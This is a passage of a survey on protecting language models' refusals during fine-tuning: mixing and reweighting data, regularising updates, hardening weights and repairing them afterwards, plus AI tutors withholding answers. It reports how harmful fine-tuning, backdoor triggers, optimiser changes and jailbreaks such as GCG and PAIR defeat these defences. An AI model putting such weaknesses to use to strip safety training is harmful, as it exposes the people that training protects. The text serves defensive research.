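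*Data to Defense* avoids separate safety data by rewriting ordinary training texts to carry safety cues. Its authors collected more than 500 words and phrases about responsible behaviour, and GPT-4o worked them into 5% of the training texts. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, they calculated the perplexity under the model they wanted to protect:

$$\mathrm{ppl}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

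One way to train safety together with the specialised task is to rewrite the training answers over several rounds. A chemistry answer, for example, might gain a passage on safe handling. Each round discards rewrites whose helpfulness score has dropped by more than 10%, keeps the three with the highest perplexity, and rewrites those again. High perplexity means the model predicts the text poorly, so it should have more to learn from it. Without the helpfulness check, the process produced nonsense.

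When the rewritten texts were used only during fine-tuning, they worked about as well as ordinary safety data for Llama 3 8B, which replied safely to 83.6% of harmful requests with rewritten texts and 82.7% with safety data. They worked less well for Mistral 7B, where the figures were 72.2% and 84.5%. Llama kept more of its general helpfulness with rewritten texts, scoring 3.80 out of 5 compared with 3.62 with safety data. Liu and colleagues tested only general instructions with harmful examples mixed in, so the benefit for specialised or harmless data is unknown.

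A gentler alternative to filtering is to keep every example but give suspicious ones less weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, do this with their Bayesian Data Scheduler. It trains the model on safety data and the customer's examples together, and learns a score $w_i$ for each of the customer's examples. A softmax turns the scores into weights $s_i$ that add up to 1. Leaving out the prior and the random noise that the method adds, each score changes in proportion to

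$$-\,s_i\Big(\ell_i-\sum_k s_k\ell_k\Big)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on example $i$. An example gains weight if its loss is below the weighted average and loses weight if it is above. Suppose three examples have equal weights and losses of 1, 1 and 4. The average is 2, so the first two scores rise and the third falls. Harmful examples tend to keep a high loss because they contradict the safety data. The comparison with the average is essential, since with simpler weighting rules the weights of harmless examples fell too, and the model learned little.

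On Llama 2 7B, the attack success rate stayed between 1.1% and 1.8% as the harmful share of the data rose from zero to 100%. With only 100 safety examples and 10% harmful data, it was 1.7%. Hu and colleagues also report rates of around 1% on examples that teach an obedient identity. But we can learn little about benign fine-tuning from the test on harmless data, because ordinary training gave a rate of only 1.3% there. The method could also give too little weight to harmless but difficult examples, since these have a high loss too.

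### Changing the updates

Lisa, from 2024, is an early method that alternates between safety and task training. By default, it takes 100 steps on safety data, then 900 on the task, and repeats. With alternation alone, the long task phase undid much of the safety phase. The attack success rate was 48.4% with the 100/900 split, compared with 46.0% for equal phases and 51.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. Lisa therefore penalises the squared distance between the current weights and those at the end of the previous phase. This penalty lets the safety phases stay short, which saves computing time.

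In the original tests by Huang and colleagues, Lisa reduced the average attack success rate from 48.3% to 39.6%, but it made no difference on harmless data (34.6% before and 34.9% after). Ham and colleagues later found a clear benefit on harmless data. They started from a safety-trained chat model, while Huang and colleagues started from a base version of Llama 2 that they had aligned themselves. The drift penalty may help more when the starting model is safer, because there is more safety to preserve.

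*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies the drift penalty only to tokens that matter for refusal. To find these tokens, the researchers had a safety-trained model reply to harmful requests, then compared its next-token probabilities with those of the base model. The 50 tokens whose probability had risen most included "I", "cannot" and "but". Making these tokens more likely cut the base Qwen2.5 7B model's attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while making 50 random tokens more likely had no such effect.

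Their method, PACT, trains on the task while keeping the probabilities of these tokens close to those of the original model. This is harder with harmful training data, because the original model is less likely to refuse after reading a harmful request and half of a compliant answer. PACT therefore mixes in the predictions the original model makes without seeing the request. The table shows the effect of adding each part in turn, for Qwen2.5 7B trained on news classification with 10% harmful data.

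| Drift penalty | Attack success on HarmBench | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 73.0% | 89.3% |
| The 50 refusal tokens only | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| More weight on the most important of them | 51.5% | 89.2% |
| Predictions without the request mixed in | 10.5% | 88.7% |
| Less mixing later in the reply (full PACT) | 13.5% | 89.1% |

Most of the improvement came from correcting the original model's predictions, while restricting the penalty to refusal tokens helped only a little. Wang and colleagues got the best safety with a penalty weight of 3 and found that weights above 5 interfered with the task.

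PACT's test on harmless data was not very informative, because ordinary fine-tuning on news classification raised the attack success rate only from 7.0% to 8.0%. PACT brought it down to 6.0%, but accuracy fell from 90.9% to 88.6%. Because PACT mainly preserves the wording of refusals, it probably leaves a model as vulnerable to prefilling as the original was.

The Surgery method regularises attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. Every layer has several attention heads, and many of them put much of their attention on a single token, usually the first, which researchers call an attention sink. For head $h$, let $\alpha_h$ be the average attention that other tokens pay to the sink. Surgery measures how this differs between harmful replies and refusals, and adds a penalty to the task loss when it is higher for harmful replies:

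$$d_h=\alpha_h(\text{harmful})-\alpha_h(\text{refusal}),\qquad \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\max(0,d_h)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all heads. On harmless mathematics data, Surgery reduced Llama 3 8B's attack success rate from 15.1% to 5.5%, and accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. When 10% of the data was harmful, the attack success rate fell from 27.6% to 8.9%.

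The explanation is less convincing than the results. As the harmful share rose from zero to 50%, the number of heads with a positive $d_h$ in a model trained with Lisa rose only from 553 to 580. The paper also contradicts itself on whether switching off these heads reduces harm, as a heading states, or increases it, as the text states.

Surgery is also sensitive to its settings. Raising $\lambda$ from 300 to 500 increased the attack success rate of Qwen2.5 14B from 11.3% to 22.2% and cut its accuracy from 90.8% to 86.7%. With a learning rate ten times the default, Llama's attack success rate was 23.3% and its accuracy was only 6.2%.

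### Adding a harmful module, then removing it

Buffer-and-Reinforce relies on the fact that a model learns little from an example it already fits. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of $p$, the training signal for that token's score is proportional to $1-p$. A harmful answer that the model would almost never give might have $p=0.01$ at some token, which makes this factor 0.99. If something else has already raised $p$ to 0.9, the factor is only 0.1.

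The fine-tuning service first trains a small adapter, BufferLoRA, to make the model comply with harmful requests. It attaches this adapter, freezes it, and trains a second adapter on the customer's data. Training puts little pressure on the second adapter to learn harmful compliance, because the first already supplies it. The service then removes BufferLoRA, which also removes the harmful behaviour. Finally, it merges in a third adapter trained to restore refusals. Training that adapter on refusals alone made the model refuse everything, so the training data also include harmless requests with helpful answers.

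With 10% harmful data, using BufferLoRA during training cut the attack success rate from 75.2% to 18.0% and raised accuracy from 68.4% to 75.4%. Adding the third adapter cut the attack success rate further, to 8.4%, and raised accuracy to 77.5%. BufferLoRA has to be thoroughly harmful for this to work. When Ham and colleagues trained both of the service's adapters on only 100 examples each, BufferLoRA made the model comply 23.8% of the time, and attacks on the finished model succeeded 20.8% of the time.

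The reason the method helps with harmless data is less obvious, because these data contain no harmful answers to learn. Ham and colleagues found that even mathematics problems pushed the lower layers of a safety-trained model away from the direction of its safety training. When the model was already jailbroken, this effect almost disappeared. Yi and colleagues had found no conflict on harmless data, but they used a different measure, comparing the task gradient with the gradient of a refusal loss. The result also fits the idea that harmless data can teach a model to comply more readily. If BufferLoRA already makes the model compliant, the customer's adapter doesn't need to learn compliance.

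Security Vector, an earlier method that also used a temporary harmful module, reduced the rate on harmless data from 33.0% to only 24.3%. Much of the improvement to 8.7% with Buffer-and-Reinforce may therefore come from the adapter merged in afterwards. Anyone who obtained BufferLoRA could use it to jailbreak the model. Buffer-and-Reinforce may also become less effective if future models are harder to jailbreak, and it may not work on models larger than those tested, which had 4 to 13 billion parameters.

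### Comparing the methods

The table compares each method with ordinary fine-tuning. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points and come from training on data that is 10% harmful. The last column gives attack success rates after training on harmless data, with the rate for ordinary fine-tuning first and the rate for the method second.

| Method | Extra data needed | Extra computing | Change in accuracy | Harmless data |
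|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Safety data | 7% more time | +0.4 | 33.0% → 7.9% |
| Data to Defense | None, but GPT-4o rewrites texts | Rewriting before training | Not measured | Not tested |
| Bayesian Data Scheduler | 100 to 1,000 safety examples | Updating a score for each example | +0.6 | 1.3% → 1.1% |
| SafeGrad | 10 to 200 safety examples | 3.8 times the memory-hours | −0.6 | 15.1% → 13.1% |
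| Lisa | Safety data | 8% more time | −0.1 | 34.6% → 34.9% |
| PACT | Harmful requests, to find the tokens | Two extra passes through the original model | −0.8 to −3.1 | 8.0% → 6.0% |
| Surgery | Refusals and harmful replies | 26% more time | +3.8 | 15.1% → 5.5% |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | 5,000 harmful requests with both kinds of reply, and 5,000 harmless ones | 30 minutes once, then almost none | +7.6 | 33.0% → 8.7% |

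These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the models, tasks and judges differ. For example, several of the papers used Lisa for comparison, and its results varied widely. With 10% harmful data, its attack success rate was 40.2% in its own paper, 29.9% in the tests by Ham and colleagues, and 14.8% in those by Liu and colleagues. The computing time it needed also varied, from 8% more than ordinary fine-tuning to nearly three times as much.

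Mixing, Surgery and Buffer-and-Reinforce were the only methods that greatly reduced the attack success rate on harmless data, and all three results come from mathematics problems. The main comparisons also measure accuracy on narrow tasks, such as classifying reviews or solving word problems, and don't report over-refusal, so a tutoring model that refused to discuss drugs in a biology lesson could still do well on all of them.

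A company that writes its own training examples should first try mixing safety examples into them. In tests by Ham and colleagues, this added about 17 seconds to a four-minute training run. The safety examples should include harmless questions on sensitive subjects, with helpful answers, as well as refusals. With DeRTa, adding harmless prompts that sounded dangerous removed most of the over-refusal but made the model somewhat less resistant to attacks.

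## Can safety be hardened before fine-tuning or restored after it?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can only prepare the model before release, because it can't mix in safety data or correct the gradients during later training as a fine-tuning service can. A company that already has a specialised model with weakened refusals needs to repair it, preferably without retraining it.

### Simulating harmful training in advance

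Ordinary safety training makes a model reply safely with its current weights, while hardening also tries to keep its replies safe after someone else trains it further. Huang and colleagues, who also developed Lisa, introduced two early hardening methods.

Vaccine, from 2024, starts from the observation that harmful fine-tuning shifts a model's activations. During safety training, it adds a disturbance $\epsilon$ to the activations, chosen to do as much damage as possible to the safe replies, and trains the model to give those replies anyway:

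$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta,\epsilon)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is the loss on safe replies to harmful requests, and $\rho$ limits the size of the disturbance. Latent adversarial training is similar, but its disturbance imitates a jailbreak instead of later training.

Booster, from 2025, simulates one step of harmful training. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$ be the loss on harmful requests with compliant answers, and $g$ its gradient. Booster minimises

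$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}\Big(\theta-\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\Big)\Big]$$

The bracket measures how much one harmful step of length $\rho$ would improve the model's fit to the harmful answers. For a small step this is about $\rho\|g\|$, so Booster trains the model to have a small gradient on harmful examples. If a customer later uploads similar examples, training on them should change the weights very little. The first term is essential because a model that had already learned the harmful answers would also have a small gradient.

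*Antibody* builds on Booster in three ways. It recalculates $\lambda$ at every step:

$$\lambda_t=\max\Big(0,\;\frac{a_t-g_{\text{sharp}}\cdot g_{\text{align}}}{\|g_{\text{sharp}}\|^2}\Big)$$

where $g_{\text{align}}$ is the gradient of the alignment loss, $g_{\text{sharp}}$ is the gradient of the bracket, and $a_t$ is the least progress required on the bracket. If the ordinary alignment step already makes that much progress, $\lambda_t$ is zero. The second addition trains the model to keep refusing with the weights it would have after one simulated harmful step.

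The third addition acts during the customer's fine-tuning. It compares how likely the model finds the customer's answer $y_i$ with how likely it finds a stock refusal $y_r$:

$$r_i=\log\frac{P_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{P_\theta(y_r\mid x_i)},\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

The weight $w_i$ sets how much the model learns from example $i$, and $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. A safety-trained model is more likely to refuse a harmful request than to comply, so harmful examples get little weight.

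The table gives results for Llama 2 7B after LoRA training on 1,000 examples based on GSM8K mathematics problems. The accuracy figures are for training data in which 20% of the examples were harmful. They are low because the model is weak at mathematics.

| Method | Attack success, harmless data | Attack success, 20% harmful data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training and fine-tuning | 2.05% | 23.94% | 10.90% |
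| Vaccine | 1.29% | 23.60% | 11.70% |
| Lisa | 0.95% | 5.86% | 9.23% |
| Booster | 1.38% | 9.06% | 16.27% |
| *Antibody* | 0.95% | 1.24% | 15.07% |

Vaccine made almost no difference to the attack here, and its average over four tasks was worse than that of ordinary training (40.9% compared with 33.6%). *Antibody* had the lowest average, 7.0%, but its rate on general instructions was 24.2%, about twice Lisa's.

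Much of *Antibody*'s protection comes from the part that acts during fine-tuning. Hardening with the adaptive $\lambda_t$ alone left an attack success rate of 13.0%. The example weights reduced this to 4.4%, and training the model to refuse after a simulated step reduced it to 1.2%. Booster reached 9.1% in the same setting with a constant $\lambda$, so making $\lambda$ adaptive doesn't appear to help by itself. A developer that releases its model's weights can't make others use the example weights when they fine-tune it.

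### Longer simulated attacks

Simulating one training step poorly approximates an attacker who trains for thousands of steps. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduced PATCHER, which simulates hundreds of steps and is designed for attackers who retrain all the weights.

PATCHER alternates between attack and defence. In the attack phase, it trains a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, $\delta$. In the defence phase, it trains the model to reply safely both with and without this change:

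$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

The main experiments used $\alpha=0.5$. PATCHER uses each $\delta$ for 1,000 defence steps before computing a new one, and repeats this cycle 15 times. An earlier method, TAR, also simulated attacks of many steps but computed a new attack for each defence step, so long attacks required too much computation. PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary refusal training, or 1.55 times with the two phases running in parallel on separate processors.

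The researchers also explain mathematically why longer simulated attacks should help. Ideally, each defence step would use the gradient that improves safety after a real attack of $T_{\text{test}}$ steps. The defender only has a gradient from a simulated attack of $T_{\text{train}}$ steps. If the real attack is at least as long as the simulated one and the learning rate $\eta$ is small, the relative error in the gradient is at most about

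$$\eta\,\big[M_-T_{\text{test}}+M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big]$$

$M_-$ and $M_+$ limit how quickly the gradients of the harmful and safe losses can change, and $G$ limits how large the harmful loss's gradient can be relative to the safe loss's gradient. A longer simulation reduces the second term, but the first term grows with the length of the real attack whatever the defender does. Using the same $\delta$ for $k$ steps adds an error proportional to $\eta^2k$, which is small if $\eta$ is small.

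Robustness improved quickly as the simulated attack grew from 50 to 300 steps, then levelled off. Reusing each $\delta$ for longer made the model less robust. The attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 8.8% when each $\delta$ was used for 200 steps to 18.2% when it was used for 1,000.

The proof assumes that the defender simulates the attack with the attacker's own data, and the experimental results depend on whether this holds. The researchers hardened Qwen2.5 1.5B with several methods, then fine-tuned all its weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench. In the first column, the harmful examples came from the same collection as those in the simulated attacks.

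| Safety training | Same collection | Second collection | Third collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

PATCHER was the only method that clearly helped, but it lost most of its advantage with the third collection. TAR's result may be unfairly poor because the researchers shortened its training to match the other methods' budget.

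The size of the benefit also depends on the judge. Under the main judge, the attack success rate, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, was 51.1% after refusal training and 20.9% with PATCHER, a reduction of 59%. PATCHER also had lower rates under four other judges, but the reductions were only 22% to 27%, with rates of 13.5% to 21.6% after refusal training and 10.2% to 16.9% with PATCHER.

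Hardening the weights unexpectedly made jailbreaks less effective. The success rate fell from 53.5% to 15.0% for GCG's optimised suffixes and from 95.5% to 53.5% for PAIR's rewritten prompts.

### Limits against determined attackers

Attackers can choose training settings that a defender didn't simulate. Changing only the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, raised the overall attack success rate against PATCHER from 4.0% to 44.9%. LoRA training at a higher learning rate raised it above 60%.

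An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and another defence against simple, well-known attacks that require no further training. Attack success rates rose from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and the test. The defences had made refusals harder to train away, but the models still had harmful knowledge from pretraining. The countermeasure that Kuo and colleagues proposed reduced these attacks' success by only 10% to 20%.

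Developers should therefore not rely on these methods to make it safe to publish the weights of a dangerous model.

### Can hardening protect an honest company?

An attacker can try many training settings and keep whichever works, so a defence against attackers has to be judged by its worst case. An honest company trains with ordinary settings and doesn't search for weaknesses, so it needs to limit how much safety the model loses in a typical run. A defence that fails against attackers could still reduce that loss.

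There is little evidence that hardening a model beforehand keeps it safe when it is fine-tuned on harmless data. In the *Antibody* tests on harmless mathematics data, the attack success rate was 2.05% with ordinary training and 0.95% with *Antibody*, or about 14 and 7 of 699 harmful requests. But the rate with ordinary training was already low, and Lisa did as well as *Antibody* without any hardening beforehand.

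Li and colleagues tested SaLoRA, which keeps LoRA updates away from directions that are important for safety during fine-tuning. It barely helped when 5% of the data were harmful, cutting the attack success rate from 96% to 84% in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 94% to 88% in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. With SaLoRA, both models refused 99% of harmful requests after training on 5,000 harmless Alpaca examples. They conclude that SaLoRA is better suited to preventing accidental losses of safety than to stopping attacks.

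That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment can't support it, because there was almost no accidental loss of safety to prevent. With ordinary LoRA, the Qwen model's refusal rate fell only from 100% to 99%, and the Llama model's rose from 82% to 95%. A better test would harden a model, fine-tune it on harmless data with settings known to weaken refusals, and compare it with an unhardened model over several random seeds.

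Hardening may also protect less when the fine-tuning data is harmless, because these methods simulate training on harmful answers and harmless data may change the weights in other ways. When PATCHER's developers mixed the harmful examples with general instructions instead of mathematics problems, attacks succeeded more often. The developers suggest that general instructions interfere more with the hardened refusals. If so, hardening may protect least against the kind of harmless data that weakens safety most.

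Hardening can also make a model more difficult to specialise. After hardening with PATCHER, Qwen2.5 1.5B reached 29.6% accuracy on mathematics when fine-tuning updated all its weights, but only 16.6% to 20.0% with LoRA. PATCHER's developers think a model trained to resist small changes to its weights may also resist useful ones, and they report a larger drop for Booster. But in the *Antibody* tests, which also used LoRA, Booster improved accuracy, so the drop seems to depend on the setup.

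*Antibody*'s example weights could cause a different problem for tutoring. If the original model tends to refuse a harmless chemistry question about poisons, a lesson that answers it will get a low weight. The tutor would then learn less from that lesson, though the low weight might also protect the model's refusals, since learning to answer such questions can weaken them.

### Restoring refusals with SPECTRA

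*GradShield* (2026) describes repairs after fine-tuning as methods that project, merge or mask weights. Chhabra and colleagues' method, SPECTRA, instead adds a refusal signal to the weights. It uses no gradient-based training and needs only the original safety-trained model, the specialised model and some example prompts.

The first step finds the refusal direction $r$ in the original model by comparing its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Chhabra and colleagues tested whether the specialised model's own refusal direction would work as well, using an early version of the method on a medical version of Llama 2. GCG's success rate fell from 31% to 4% with the original model's direction, but only to 25% with the specialised model's. They made both edits at the layer where refusal was easiest to control in the specialised model, which was not always the same layer as in the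 original.

The second step finds which outputs of that layer are most active on harmful prompts. Let $W$ be a weight matrix in the layer, and let the columns of $X$ be the activations that enter it while the specialised model processes replies to harmful prompts. SPECTRA looks for a simpler matrix $\tilde W$, of rank at most $\rho$, that gives nearly the same outputs on this text:

$$\tilde W=\arg\min_{\mathrm{rank}(\tilde W)\le\rho}\big\|WX-\tilde WX\big\|_F^2$$

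The solution is $\tilde W=\Pi W$, where $\Pi$ comes from a singular value decomposition of $WX$, a standard way to find the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. If the columns of $U$ are the top $\rho$ output directions, then $\Pi=UU^\top$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in those directions and removes the rest.

The third step changes the weights:

$$W'=W+\alpha\,r\,r^\top\tilde W$$

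where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. To see the effect, take any input $x$ to this matrix, with original output $h=Wx$. The new output is

$$h'=W'x=Wx+\alpha\,r\,r^\top\Pi Wx=h+\big(\alpha\,r^\top\Pi h\big)\,r=h+\beta r$$

with $\beta=\alpha\,r^\top\Pi h$. The edit therefore adds a multiple of the refusal direction to every output, and the size of the multiple depends on the input. For a harmful prompt, much of $h$ should lie in the directions that $\Pi$ keeps and point towards refusal, so $\beta$ should be large. For a harmless prompt, $\Pi$ should remove more of $h$, and what remains should point less towards refusal.

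An invented three-dimensional example shows what the projection does. Suppose $\Pi$ keeps the first two coordinates, $r=(0.6,\,0,\,0.8)$ and $\alpha=0.1$. A harmful prompt gives $h=(5,2,0)$, so $r^\top\Pi h=3$ and $\beta=0.3$. A harmless prompt gives $h=(0.5,1,4)$. The projection removes the 4, leaving $r^\top\Pi h=0.3$ and $\beta=0.03$. Without the projection, the harmless prompt would have $\beta=0.35$ and get a stronger push towards refusal than the harmful one.

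The algebra does not guarantee that real prompts behave like this. For the Llama models, Chhabra and colleagues kept between about half and three quarters of the output directions, so the projection removes much less than in the example. Part of the selectivity must come from harmful prompts already pointing more towards refusal. In the medical Llama model, they confirmed that the added signal was much stronger for harmful prompts than for harmless ones at the last token before the reply, but it was hardly selective at an earlier token.

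They also examined why this model's refusal signal had weakened. The layer that SPECTRA edits was writing about a quarter less of the signal than in the original model, mostly because earlier layers were passing on a weaker signal. Changes to the edited layer's own weights caused almost none of the loss. SPECTRA therefore compensates for damage elsewhere in the model without repairing it.

### Results on medical, legal and financial models

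The table shows attack success rates before and after the repair for the specialised models whose weaknesses Chhabra and colleagues had measured. GCG and TAP are automated jailbreaks, and the last column covers plain harmful requests from each model's field.

| Specialised model | GCG | TAP | Requests from its field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 31% → 6% | 22% → 0% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
| Llama 2, legal | 66% → 43% | 58% → 0% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
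| Llama 2, financial | 62% → 47% | 28% → 0% | 8.5% → 7.1% |
| Gemma 2, medical | 36% → 0% | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
| Gemma 2, financial | 66% → 1% | 8% → 10% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

Chhabra and colleagues optimised the GCG suffixes separately against the repaired models, which makes those results more convincing than a test with old suffixes. The repaired models also improved on requests from each field, even though SPECTRA used no medical, legal or financial safety data. This improvement is largest for the Gemma models. For the financial Llama model, it amounts to two of 142 requests, and two other attacks worked as often as before.

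Accuracy in each field stayed about the same. The financial Gemma model, which gained the most safety, also lost the most general ability. Its score on a test of yes-or-no questions fell from 91% to 86%.

On 1,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, false refusals rose by an average of 0.2 percentage points. ROSI, another method that adds a refusal direction to the weights, raised them by 7.5 points. However, few Alpaca instructions sound dangerous, so this test is weak evidence of how often the model would wrongly refuse the borderline questions that a medical assistant or biology tutor would receive.

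The base models are a more serious limitation. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Gemma 2 from 2024, and unlike many newer models, neither reasons at length before answering. Chhabra and colleagues also tuned $\alpha$ for each specialised model, and they used AdvBench both for some of the data to find the refusal direction and for the general harmful requests in testing. A company with a newer model would have to repeat the tuning and testing. It would also need access to the weights, which customers of a fine-tuning service don't have.

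### Safe LoRA and merging

Safe LoRA repairs an adapter by removing part of what it learned. It subtracts the base model's weights from those of the safety-trained version to find the directions in which safety training moved the model. It then projects the adapter layers that deviate most from those directions back onto them.

This assumes that the directions are specific to safety, but experiments by Ponkshe and colleagues suggest they aren't. Projection could therefore keep some of the harm and discard some of the specialised skill. In one test by Li and colleagues, Safe LoRA reduced a Qwen model's accuracy at classifying news from 90% to 58%, and the attack still worked 99.8% of the time.

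Merging combines the weights of the specialised model, $\theta^{*}$, with those of a safe model, $\theta_0$. In its simplest form, this is an average:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=(1-t)\,\theta^{*}+t\,\theta_0$$

Setting $t=1$ restores the safe model but loses the specialised training, so the method depends on finding an intermediate value that keeps enough of both. SafeMERGE merges only selected layers. In tests by Chhabra and colleagues, it raised false refusals on Alpaca by an average of 15.0 percentage points, far more than SPECTRA did. They don't report how well SafeMERGE resisted attacks, so their tests don't establish which method gives the better balance.

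### Defences from different stages

A May 2026 survey by Li and colleagues tested whether defences at one stage could stop attacks from another. The attacks were backdoors, which make a model misbehave when the prompt contains a hidden trigger. The table gives results for versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. Antidote is a repair method that deletes the weights it identifies as harmful.

| Defence | Attack | Llama | Qwen |
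|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, before fine-tuning | Trigger hidden in the token embeddings | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Antidote, after fine-tuning | Backdoor from poisoned training data | 84% → 44% | 4% → 6% |
| Safe LoRA, after fine-tuning | Backdoor from poisoned training data | 80% → 70% | 8% → 0% |
| Safe LoRA, after fine-tuning | Backdoored adapter merged with a harmless one | 95% → 91% | 91% → 91% |

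Vaccine and two similar methods failed against the first attack on every model tested. They prepare a model to withstand training that changes its middle layers, whereas this attack works through the numbers that represent each token at the input. Safe LoRA had almost no effect in the last row, even though the attack and the defence both take place after training. Li and colleagues think this is because the backdoor was in parts of the network that have little to do with refusal.

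All the models in these tests had 1 to 4 billion parameters. The tests also used backdoors, which are a deliberate attack, so the results don't show how these defences would handle accidental damage from harmless data.

The survey recommends combining defences from different stages. It cites Vaccine and Lisa as complementary, but the experiment it refers to tested Lisa alone. The *Antibody* results are better evidence, since adding protection during fine-tuning greatly reduced the attack success rate of a model that had already been hardened. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) examines the narrower question of whether protecting a model's internal representations and protecting its weights reinforce each other when a developer does both during safety training.

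Repairs can also make a model less safe. When Li and colleagues applied Antidote to a backdoored Llama 3.2 3B model that had never had safety training, the model's attack success rate on harmful requests without the trigger rose from 4% to 88%. Anyone who repairs a model should therefore repeat the full safety comparison afterwards, including the harmless requests.

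## What does safety mean for an AI tutor?

An AI tutor should refuse to help with fraud or malware, like any other safety-aligned model. It also has to decide when to withhold harmless information, because a student who gets the answer to an exercise too early may not learn how to solve it. Researchers call it answer leakage when a tutor reveals a solution it should have withheld. The tutor can instead provide scaffolding, which consists of hints and questions that help the student work out the answer.

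### How giving the answer can do harm

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a math topic, and the students worked through practice problems and then took an exam without any help. Each exam problem tested the same idea as one of the practice problems.

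During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a plain chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4. The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with a longer prompt. Teachers wrote the correct solution and a list of common mistakes for this prompt, which also included an instruction to give hints without the full answer.

The table is based on scores from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The figure for each of the two AI groups is the average of the group without AI plus the estimated effect of the tool.

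| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48%, but students who had used it then scored 17% lower on the exam than students who had never had AI. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had no measurable effect on exam scores.

When the researchers repeatedly asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time, so its errors could also explain the result. But on problems where its reasoning was often faulty, students did worse in practice and not noticeably worse on the matching exam problem. Arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as faulty reasoning did, although students who were following the steps should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. Bastani and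 colleagues concluded that students were mostly copying. The most common message to GPT Base was a request for the answer, which supports this conclusion.

This is good evidence that a chatbot can get in the way of learning, but weaker evidence that correct answers do. GPT Tutor had the right solutions and also withheld them, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two safeguards. For problems that GPT Base always solved correctly, the researchers' analysis implies that exam scores fell by 3.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7, which could be chance. A current model would solve nearly all of the study's problems, so repeating the experiment with one would be a cleaner test of the effect of correct answers.

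Students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, though they had, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes a later three-month study of chess clubs by Bastani and co-authors, in which players who could get AI help on demand made less than half the gains of a comparison group. The study examined why students rely on such help even when they understand that it holds them back. A student's request for the answer is therefore a poor guide to what the student needs.

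### When should a tutor give the answer?

Some researchers treat withholding the answer as the ideal in every case. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) gives the top mark on its five-point scale only to replies that reveal none of the answer and leave the thinking to the student. But a student who already knows the method may only want to check a result, and questions about familiar material would waste that student's time.

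Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, make the right reply depend on what the student knows. They represent a subject as a graph in which each point is a concept and an arrow from one concept to another means that the first is a prerequisite of the second. Let $s$ be the set of concepts that the student has mastered, and $\mathrm{Req}(q)$ the set that question $q$ needs, including all the prerequisites further back. The decision is then

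$$g(q,s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{Req}(q)\subseteq s\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The tutor may give a direct answer only if $g(q,s)=1$. If the student lacks even one of the concepts, a direct answer counts as unsafe, and the tutor should teach instead. It should start from what the paper calls the teaching frontier, the missing concepts whose immediate prerequisites the student already has:

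$$F(q,s)=\{v\in\mathrm{Req}(q)\setminus s:\ \mathrm{Pred}(v)\subseteq s\}$$

where $\mathrm{Pred}(v)$ is the set of immediate prerequisites of concept $v$.

Take a simplified graph with three concepts from linear algebra, in which the determinant leads to the characteristic polynomial, and that leads to the eigenvalue. A student asks for the eigenvalues of the matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\2&3\end{pmatrix}$$

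Subtracting an unknown $\lambda$ from the two diagonal entries and taking the determinant gives the characteristic polynomial, $\lambda^2-7\lambda+10=(\lambda-5)(\lambda-2)$. Its roots, 5 and 2, are the eigenvalues.

| The student has mastered | $g(q,s)$ | What the tutor should do |
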